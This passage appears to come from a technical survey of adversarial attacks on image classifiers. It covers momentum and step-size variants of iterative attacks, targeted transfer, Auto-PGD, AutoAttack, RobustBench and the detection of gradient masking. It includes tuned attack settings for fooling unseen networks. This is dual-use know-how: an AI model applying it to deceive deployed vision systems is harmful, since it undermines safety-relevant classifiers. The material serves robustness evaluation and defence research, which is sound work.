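More steps generally help or do no harm against the network that supplies the gradients, but they can reduce transfer to other networks. Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both FGSM, and 28.2% of the images fooled Inception v4. With ten steps, the rate fell to 22.8% for I-FGSM and rose to 48.8% for MI-FGSM. I-FGSM's rate declined gradually as T grew, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Dong and colleagues concluded that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and that momentum reduces the problem.

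The finding that momentum preserves transfer as T increases holds for Dong and colleagues' range of one to ten steps but can't be extended to longer runs. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested the images on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM's success rate was steadier, but it also declined.

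Both papers define I-FGSM with α = ε/T, so a sweep over T also changes the step size. With ε = 16, each step moves a pixel by 8 when T = 2 and by 0.8 when T = 20. The final perturbation also tends to be smaller in a longer run, because the gradient signs have more opportunities to cancel. If each sign were a coin toss, a pixel would end on average 0.5ε from its original value after two steps and only 0.18ε after twenty. Real gradients are less random, but the effect has the same direction. Some of I-FGSM's decline may therefore come from making smaller changes to the image rather than from overfitting. Repeating the sweep with a fixed α and clipping would help to separate these two causes.

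*The Power of Decaying Steps* attributes the decline to overshooting and oscillation around the best point, but overfitting is a more plausible cause. The paper's supplement plots the loss on the surrogate and on a second target network, and describes both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as overfitting. Overshooting fits the sweep poorly because a step can overshoot by no more than its own length, so the damage should be greater at two steps of 8 than at twenty steps of 0.8.

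I-FGSM's transfer does not always peak so early, either. In *LGV* (2022), the attack using a single network as surrogate reached its highest success rate at around 50 steps against all eight target networks. If the step size stayed fixed as T grew, the extra steps would have let pixels move further, which α = ε/T does not allow. *LGV* also proposes a stronger surrogate, made of 40 sets of weights saved during extra training. With this surrogate, the success rate against two Inception networks was already falling at 50 steps, while the rate against the ResNet targets had just levelled off. The best T thus depends on the target as well as the surrogate. An attacker who can't query the target can still choose T by testing the images on another network that wasn't used to make them. *LGV* used validation success rates in a similar way and chose 50 steps, which favoured the baseline over its own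 method.

### Why targeted transfer takes hundreds of steps

For years, researchers regarded targeted transfer as extremely difficult, and the best methods trained extra models for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, traced much of the difficulty to the habit of stopping after a few iterations, before the attacks had converged. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises their result: given enough steps, even I-FGSM combined with simple transfer techniques does well. They also improved the results by a large margin with a simpler loss, the negative logit of the target class:

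$$J_{\text{logit}}(x', y^*) = -z_{y^*}(x')$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the same class is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p)\Big(\nabla_x z_{y^*} - \sum_{j \ne y^*} w_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p}$$

where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class. MI-FGSM's normalisation cancels the factor 1 − p, but a difference in direction remains. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to whichever classes the surrogate currently ranks as its main rivals, and the logit loss just raises it. Another network may have other rivals, which could be one reason why the simpler loss transfers better.

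*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success rates with the logit loss after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, for every pairing of four networks as surrogate and target. Averaged over all twelve pairings, the rates were 8.4%, 19.5% and 22.4%, so most of the gain came by step 100. In the most favourable pairing, they were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%. A long run can't make up for a poor surrogate, since the rate in the worst pairing was 1.3% after 300 steps.

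These attacks combined momentum with smoothing each gradient across neighbouring pixels and randomly resizing and padding the image before computing the gradient. The random changes may explain why a long run helps here but harms plain I-FGSM, since each step uses a different version of the image and the perturbation has to work on hundreds of them. Whether the attack is targeted also matters, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can end in any of 999 wrong classes, for which the early steps may be enough, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular class.

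Three hundred steps are now standard for targeted attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 300 steps for these and ten for untargeted attacks, with a budget ε of 16/255 and a step size α of 1.6/255 in both cases. Over 300 steps, αT is 30ε, enough for a pixel to cross its whole allowed interval fifteen times. With α = ε/T, each step would move a pixel by only about a twentieth of a grey level.

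### Why sign steps fail to settle

The usual remedy for an iterative method that keeps circling its goal is to shorten the steps as it goes. To apply this to MI-FGSM, one first has to find out what its step size is in the sense that optimisation theory gives the term. For a pixel i with a nonzero accumulator entry mᵢ,

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|m_i|}\, m_i$$

A sign step is therefore an ordinary momentum step with a separate step size α/|mᵢ| for every pixel. With α = 1.6, an accumulator entry of 0.5 gives a step size of 3.2 and an entry of 0.005 gives 320. The pixel moves by 1.6 either way, but near a maximum, where gradients shrink, this step size grows when it should fall. The same is true of I-FGSM, with the current gradient in place of the accumulator. Tao, Dai and colleagues plotted the step size of one randomly chosen pixel and found no steady decline under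 either attack.

Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, had derived the identity earlier by comparing I-FGSM with AdaGrad. AdaGrad is an optimiser that multiplies each coordinate's gradient by α/√t and divides it by √v, where v is the average of that coordinate's squared gradients up to step t. If v keeps only the current squared gradient, still divided by t, the factors of √t cancel and AdaGrad becomes I-FGSM. In this view, the sign function is a step-size rule that ignores past gradients, and the natural fix is to include them.

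Simply reducing α over time would stop a pixel from jumping back and forth, but sign steps can also fail for a reason that no choice of α will fix. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels and let the loss be

$$J(a, b) = -|a - b| - 0.1\,|a + b|$$

which has its maximum of 0 at a = b = 0. Starting from (3, 1), the gradient is (−1.1, 0.9). Once b is larger than a, it becomes (0.9, −1.1). The two signs are always opposite, so every sign step raises one pixel by as much as it lowers the other, and their sum stays at 4. The best point within reach is (2, 2), where the loss is −0.4. Ordinary gradient steps lower the sum a little each time and can reach the maximum if they shrink at a suitable rate. Momentum can help as well. After normalisation the two gradients add up to (−0.1, −0.1), and the sign of that total lowers both pixels.

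### AdaMI and MDCS

The two most recent fixes replace the sign with division by a quantity that depends on earlier steps. AdaMI, whose update the previous section gave, divides the accumulator by the root of v, which here is a running average of the accumulator's past squares. Tao, Long and colleagues also tried averaging the squares of the gradients, which is more conventional, and called that version AdaMI-G. They preferred AdaMI because its v is usually larger, which makes the steps shorter and the changes harder to see. AdaMI also multiplies each step by 1/√t, so the user can stop at any point without having chosen T in advance.

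The early steps of AdaMI are longer than α. Since v starts at zero, its first value is only (1 − β) times the square of the accumulator, so the first step moves every pixel by α/√(1 − β), or about 3.2α when β = 0.9.

Tao, Dai and colleagues took a different route with monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, or MDCS. The version for MI-FGSM, MDCS-MI, gives each pixel a multiplier d that starts at 1 and can only fall:

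$$m_{t+1} = \beta_t\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right)$$

$$x_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t+1,i}\,\}$$

Here βₜ has the role of μ. MDCS moves each pixel by α times its accumulator entry, divided by the largest absolute value the entry has had so far, or by 1 if it has never exceeded 1. Suppose α is 4 and an entry takes the values 2, 4 and −1. MI-FGSM moves the pixel by +4, +4 and −4. MDCS moves it by +4, +4 and −1, because the last entry is a quarter the size of the largest one. MDCS therefore takes full steps while successive gradients reinforce a pixel's direction and shorter steps when they begin to disagree.

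Two details matter when implementing the method from the paper. The first is the scaling problem already seen in NI-FGSM. With the L1 norm as printed, d would stay at its starting value of 1 for practically every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image, and the whole run would move the average pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level. The code behind the results probably divides by the mean absolute entry rather than the L1 norm. The second is that the paper expands the projection into a formula that rescales the pixel values before clipping them, although the projection it defines for an L∞ budget is ordinary clipping, as written above.

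### What the convergence theorems cover

Both papers prove a result of the same kind. Suppose that the loss J is concave inside the budget, that its gradients are bounded, that the step size is α/√t, and that the momentum factor decays as μλᵗ⁻¹ for some λ below 1. Then the average of the images produced along the way, x̄, satisfies

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar{x}_T) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

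where x* is the best image within the budget. Four times as many steps halve the guaranteed gap. The AdaMI theorem has a finer expression on the right, which depends on how large each pixel's accumulator entries have been. In the worst case it shrinks at the same rate.

The argument tracks the squared distance from the current image to x*. Projection never increases this distance. For a concave loss, the inner product of the gradient with the vector from the current image to x* is at least the remaining gap in J, so a step taken while the gap is large brings the image closer. This progress is reduced by errors from the finite length of the step and from old momentum, which may point in a different direction. Over T steps, the finite-length errors grow only as √T, and the momentum errors stay bounded because the momentum factor decays. The changes in distance, weighted by the inverse of the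 step size, sum to a single term of order √T if no pixel's step size ever increases. Dividing the total by T gives the result.

The last condition is the reason for the minimum in MDCS, and AdaMI does not guarantee it. Its running average v can fall by a factor of β per step, while the 1/√t schedule shrinks more and more slowly. With β = 0.9, a pixel's step size can start to grow after the tenth step. Tao, Long and colleagues write out the full proof only for a version of AdaMI without the division by √v, and sketch the rest by analogy with other optimisers. *The Power of Decaying Steps*, which shares two of its authors, points out that running averages of this kind can break the standard proof. (One term of the MDCS bound is printed without its division by T, and the AdaMI proof has the correct form.)

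The MDCS theorem does not apply to the attack that Tao, Dai and colleagues tested either. They kept α constant and returned the last image, while the theorem requires a shrinking α and the average image. They also set β and λ to 0.999, so the momentum factor barely decays in ten steps. The proof's limit on the size of the accumulator is then 1 + 0.999/0.001 = 1,000. The final bound contains the square of that number, a factor of a million, which makes it too loose to be useful for a ten-step attack.

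Concavity is the weakest assumption. Both papers defend it by noting that the budget is small and that a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can also rise along a convex curve. Mądry and colleagues found the loss landscape to be highly non-concave. On the straight line between two local maxima inside the budget, the loss dips in the middle, which a concave function cannot do. They used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, half of what the MDCS experiments allow on larger images. The dip is also a problem for the average image, which may lie there between two good ones.

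Even a perfect theorem would apply only to the surrogate's loss. Tao, Long and colleagues acknowledge that transfer resembles generalisation in machine learning and depends on more than the optimiser. In the MDCS experiments, AutoAttack, a set of strong white-box attacks built around Auto-PGD, fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 99.5% of the time. It fooled Inception v3 only 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% for MI-FGSM.

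### What MDCS adds in practice

The modified attacks may still work better, whether or not the theory is sound. Tao, Dai and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives success rates in per cent for images made on ResNet-50. MEF is a newer momentum attack that also collects gradients from points around the current image. The last three targets are vision transformers, which differ more from ResNet-50 in design than the other targets do.

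| Target | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | MEF | MDCS-MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 94.9 | 96.4 |
| MobileNet v2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Inception v3 | 36.3 | 41.3 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| ViT-B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| PiT-B | 23.1 | 23.3 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Visformer-S | 26.6 | 30.8 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

MDCS improves MI-FGSM against all six targets, though barely against PiT-B, and makes MEF worse against two of them. The gain also depends on the surrogate. Against ResNet-50, it was 0.4 points for images made on VGG-16 and 4.5 points for images made on ViT-B. Against a defence that removes noise from images before classifying them, MDCS lowered MI-FGSM's success rate from 17.4% to 16.2%. Its gains were larger against models that match images with captions. In one case, it raised the success rate of a strong existing method from 25.2% to 33.4%.

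The difference in step size confounds this comparison. MI-FGSM ran with its standard α of ε/T, while MDCS used two to four times as much, so a pixel in the MDCS runs could reverse direction several times and still reach the edge of its interval. In an ablation in the same paper, the success rate of MDCS-MI on Inception v3 rises with α and levels off at around 47% once α exceeds about 2ε/T. The main results give 41.3% for the same two networks, and this discrepancy is larger than the five-point gain over MI-FGSM. Running MI-FGSM with α = 3ε/T and clipping would show how much of the gain comes from the decreasing step sizes.

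AdaMI's gains are smaller. On images made with ResNet-34 and a budget of 8/255, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%. It also made the altered images less like ordinary ones, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, from 30.3 to 34.6. For most purposes, choosing α and T well probably matters more than either modification.

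### Settings by purpose

The settings below are sensible starting points. The decay factor for targeted attacks comes from shorter runs by Dong and colleagues, so it is worth testing separately. Feature distillation in DVERGE also takes ten steps, although it optimises a different loss.

| Purpose | ε | α | T | μ | αT/ε | Settings from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a network with its own gradients | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 0 | 5 | Mądry and colleagues |
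| Untargeted transfer | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | Dong and colleagues |
| Untargeted transfer with MDCS | 16/255 | 3.2/255 to 6.4/255 | 10 | 0.999 | 2 to 4 | Tao, Dai and colleagues |
| Targeted transfer | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 300 | 1.0 | 30 | Wang and colleagues |

Most bad choices show up in three measurements that are easy to record: the loss at every step, the share of pixels at the edge of their allowed intervals, and the success rate on a network that was not used to generate the images.

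| Wrong choice | Symptom |
|---|---|
| α too small | The loss is still climbing at the last step, and few pixels have reached the edge. |
| α too large | The loss jumps up and down between steps, and pixels flip from one edge to the other. |
| T too small | Doubling T, with α unchanged, clearly lowers robust accuracy or raises targeted success. |
| T too large | Success stays near 100% on the surrogate and falls on the other network. |
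| μ too small | Successive steps often reverse each other, and transfer is no better than I-FGSM's. |
| μ too large | The finished image is almost the same as FGSM's. |
| μ = 1 in a long run | Pixels stay at the edge long after their gradients have changed sign. |

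## Testing a model whose weights are available

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its gradients and attack it directly, without a surrogate model. The usual purpose is to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The errors an attack finds are real, but a stronger attack might find more, so the measured figure is only an upper limit. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and most of the effort in testing goes into ruling that out.

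### Measuring robust accuracy

The tester first fixes the budget and its norm, since a robust accuracy means nothing without them. Common L∞ choices are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The next choice is the loss. Cross-entropy is the default, though it fails badly on some models. The tester then runs the attack from several random starts and keeps the worst result for each image:

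$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{r}\; \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i^{(r)}) = y_i\big]$$

Here h gives the predicted class, and xᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the result of run r on image i. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Images that the model gets wrong before any attack count as errors too, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every run gives a lower accuracy than reporting the attack's best single run. Suppose two runs on ten images each cause four errors, the first on images 1 to 4 and the second on images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under either run alone, but the model classifies only four images correctly in both, so the robust accuracy is 40%. Restarts help most with images that the attack only occasionally fools the model on. If one start succeeds with probability 0.2, at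 least one of five independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The last part of the procedure is to raise the number of steps until the result stops changing. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* does this for a network built from coupled oscillators. With 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, PGD leaves robust accuracies of 79.8%, 77.9%, 76.5% and 76.1%. A ten-step test would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.7 points. Some models need more steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) goes up to 500 and finds that two earlier training methods, MART and UIAT, lose accuracy sharply as the number of steps increases.

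The number of test images limits how precisely robust accuracy can be measured. When robust accuracy is near 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 images, 1.5 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a demonstration in which two attacks leave a model with 52% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The same model has 59.5% accuracy under a stronger test on all 10,000 test images.

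When an attack's result stops changing, this shows only that this attack has stopped finding errors. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes and found that the loss tends to level off early, at values below those a better attack reaches. The shape of the loss curve is also a poor guide to robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares small networks trained to resist different perturbation budgets and finds similar average loss curves in networks with very different robust accuracies.

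### Adversarial training

The main defence that researchers test this way is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss on the original images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

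No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights using the altered images. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight rounds of backpropagation instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Some versions also train on the original images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, gives equal weight to the losses on the original and altered images.

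Adversarial training makes a network more robust but lowers its ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a conventionally trained network in the RobustBench list has 94.78% accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy in the strongest test that Croce and Hein ran. Because an adversarially trained network's weights have adapted to one attack, a test that repeats that attack with the same settings is too easy. The tester needs a stronger attack, and preferably also one of a different kind.

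### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein attribute many misleading tests to PGD's fixed step size, which does not depend on how many iterations remain or whether the loss is still rising. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with long steps to explore the whole set of allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations, N.

Each iteration uses the "PGD with Momentum" update from earlier, except that the step size now changes during the run. The update adds 75% of a new PGD step to 25% of the last displacement and projects the result into the budget. The first iteration has no previous displacement, so it is an ordinary PGD step. Under an L2 budget, the step uses the gradient rescaled to length 1 instead of the gradient's sign.

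The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the interval each pixel is allowed. A step this large moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its interval, wherever it starts, so in the early iterations the new PGD step always leads to a corner of the permitted region. The momentum term keeps the image from jumping all the way from one corner to another.

The algorithm reconsiders the step size at set checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the N iterations. Each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because the later part of the run is a local search, which benefits from frequent adjustments.

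At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must succeed to meet the 75% requirement. The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. If the loss keeps repeating the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, three steps in four raise it, but the attack makes no overall progress.

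Whenever Auto-PGD reduces the step size, it restarts the search from the image with the highest loss so far. A shorter step makes the search more local, so it should begin at the best point found. Auto-PGD also returns the highest-loss image at the end, whichever iteration produced it. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step size starts at 16 and can fall to 0.125 if every checkpoint before the last one halves it.

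This schedule depends on N, so the first 100 iterations of a run with N = 1,000 differ from a full run with N = 100. The longer run explores for more iterations, and its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each run with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. All attacks used 100 iterations and five restarts.

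Of the six fixed-step attacks, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 was most often the strongest. With cross-entropy, it left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD (lower means a stronger attack). Auto-PGD matched or beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. This comparison favors the fixed-step attacks, because a tester would have to run all six on each model to find the best one.

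On five of the 11 models where Auto-PGD did worse, the difference was less than 0.1 points. On the other six it was 2 to 7 points, and the best attack on each was PGD without momentum and with an extreme step size of 2ε, which was clearly too large for most other models. Croce and Hein suggest that the defences of these six models distort the loss so much that following its gradient closely doesn't help, and that PGD with huge steps works as an informed random search.

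In their results, removing momentum at a step of ε/4 with cross-entropy raises the average robust accuracy over the 43 models by only about 0.2 points. Momentum lowers robust accuracy by about half a point on MNIST and usually by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. The step-count experiments of Dong and colleagues showed that momentum greatly improves the attack's transfer to other networks, but in a white-box test the step size and the loss function matter more.

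### Gradient masking and the DLR loss

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial images that exist within the budget. Its simplest form comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. When the model is nearly certain of that class, the gradient is tiny. An L∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change the pixel.

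A model can reach this state without becoming any more robust. Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 10, so that 1 − p_y is about 0.00005. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the difference to 1,000 and shrinks 1 − p_y to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far too small for standard single precision to represent. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition. Its ordinary accuracy was 81.30%, and all seven attacks with cross-entropy only reduced it to 78.94%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD effective again.

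The more general remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$J_{\text{DLR}}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000, or adding 1,000 to each, does not change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when another class overtakes the true one.

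The numerator of DLR on its own is the older Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss. It avoids the softmax but still scales with the logits. On individual models, robust accuracy under the best CW attack was up to 21 points higher than under the best DLR attack, and never more than 5 points lower.

A targeted version of DLR raises the logit of a particular wrong class t:

$$J_{\text{DLR}}^{\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \bar{z}}$$

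Here z̄ is the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. It replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator because otherwise the loss would stay at −1 whenever t was the third-ranked class. It is usually stronger to run one attack for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, counting any error as a success, than to repeat the untargeted attack. An untargeted attack tends to move the input toward whichever wrong class is closest at the time, even if another would be easier to reach within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version lowered the measured robust accuracy of several models by more than 11 points.

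### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two forms of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks that fail in different circumstances. The result, AutoAttack, has fixed settings for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted;
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, for nine target classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also for nine target classes;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's output scores, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

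The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. In the standard implementation, each attack runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point, a technique called expectation over transformation, and found that the original papers had overestimated robust accuracy in all nine cases.

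The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
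| Control of level sets | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Changed training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other. Attacks using cross-entropy loss fail on the next three defences, and switching to DLR loss mostly fixes this. The last defence uses an activation function that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps whenever their ranking changes. The gradient of such a function is unreliable whichever loss is used. FAB finds no errors beyond those the model already makes, and Square Attack, which uses random search, works best. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

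### Cheaper tests

AutoAttack uses a lot of compute, and for many models most of it finds no additional adversarial examples. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoAttack with different component attacks enabled on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and one that masks its gradients. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled one of the adversarially trained models on 28.6% of 1,000 images, using about 200 forward and backward passes per image. Adding the targeted version raised the success rate to 32.2% and the total to 1,440 passes per image. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the total to 6,683 passes but didn't fool the model on any more images.

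Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5% on the model with masked gradients. A tester who skips it to save time therefore loses the only component that would reveal the masking. On the adversarially trained models, random starting points usually changed the result by 0.1 points or less. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that different starts led to similar losses.

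The targeted runs also take a lot of computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) replaces them with a single untargeted run that uses cross-entropy for its initial gradient and DLR for the rest. An improved version adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table gives the paper's results for a robust CIFAR-10 network on one H100 GPU.

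| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28 | 272 |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23 | 276 |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67 | 276 |
| The same with the extra early steps | 67.44 | 275 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29 | 1,938 |

The improved version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. Over all 12 models in the paper, the largest gap is 0.7 points. Reversing the order of the losses gave worse results than using DLR alone. The one initial gradient has so much influence because Auto-PGD's first step has length 2ε, so that gradient determines which corner of the budget the search starts from. An implementation has to recompute the best loss under DLR when it switches losses. Otherwise, no later image would count as an improvement until the prediction changed, because cross-entropy is never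 negative and DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image.

These reduced tests suit quick comparisons of adversarially trained models, which is what the experiments cover, but their results are not comparable with those of full tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points above the RobustBench values for the same models. This gap doesn't matter for comparisons within the paper, where every model gets the same test, but it is close to the difference between neighbouring places in the RobustBench ranking.

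### RobustBench and the limits of AutoAttack

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The models it lists must have gradients that are generally nonzero, no randomness and no optimisation loop in the forward pass. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

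In the package's list of downloadable models, the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. A leading 2019 model has a robust accuracy of 59.53%. The best robust accuracies on other datasets are 42.66% for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 59.68% for ImageNet at 4/255. The ranking remains a common source of test models. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) takes its ten models from a March 2026 snapshot.

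Even on models that meet the rules, AutoAttack's figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Efficient robustness evaluation via constraint relaxation* presents an attack that temporarily lets the search exceed the perturbation budget. On 105 robust models, it had higher success rates than AutoAttack with about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes. Other attacks match AutoAttack's estimates. BETA, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), does so with a standard optimiser and no restarts. For well-behaved models, AutoAttack's overestimates are small enough that its main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Its large errors occur on unusual architectures and on defences that process the image before classifying it.

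### Signs of a failed test

Some results show that an attack has missed adversarial examples. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so measured robust accuracy should not rise with ε. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so a transfer attack or a random search should never find errors that a perfect white-box attack misses.

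*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two such failures in networks that read marks on ballots. Auto-PGD's results on one network did not change steadily with ε, and two other networks returned gradients of zero. Both failures came from rounding in networks that were completely certain of their answers. A modified DLR loss fixed them, and a two-class problem needs that modification anyway because it has no third-largest logit. Spiking neural networks have a related problem. Their activations are either on or off, so testers have to substitute a smooth function to compute gradients. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* finds that these substitutes can also make gradients vanish, and adjusts their shape during the attack.

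Evaluators commonly check that robust accuracy falls as the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget grow, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) relies on these checks to argue that its defence does not mask gradients. They are worth running, but a model can pass them even when its measured robust accuracy is too high.

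The oscillator network is an example. Its robust accuracy fell smoothly with more PGD steps, and was 81.81% under Square Attack, well above the 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. But PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced it to 70.59%, so an attack made without access to the network was more effective than one that used its weights. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower robust accuracy further. Its headline result is a lead of 5.34 points over an earlier defence with 71.29%. The network would fall below 71.29% if an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under every attack, though the earlier defence has not been tested against the same transfer attack.

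When a check fails, the tester next designs an adaptive attack for the particular defence. If a defence compresses the image before classification, for instance, the tester can run the real compression on the forward pass and send the gradient back through a smooth approximation of it. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies such attacks to several compression defences. The robust accuracy of one collapses, while others that reconstruct more realistic images lose little. Against these, plain PGD with the true gradients is usually the strongest attack or close to it, which is good evidence against gradient masking. At a budget of 16/255, however, the approximation sometimes works better than the true gradient, so the same defence may need different attacks at different budgets.

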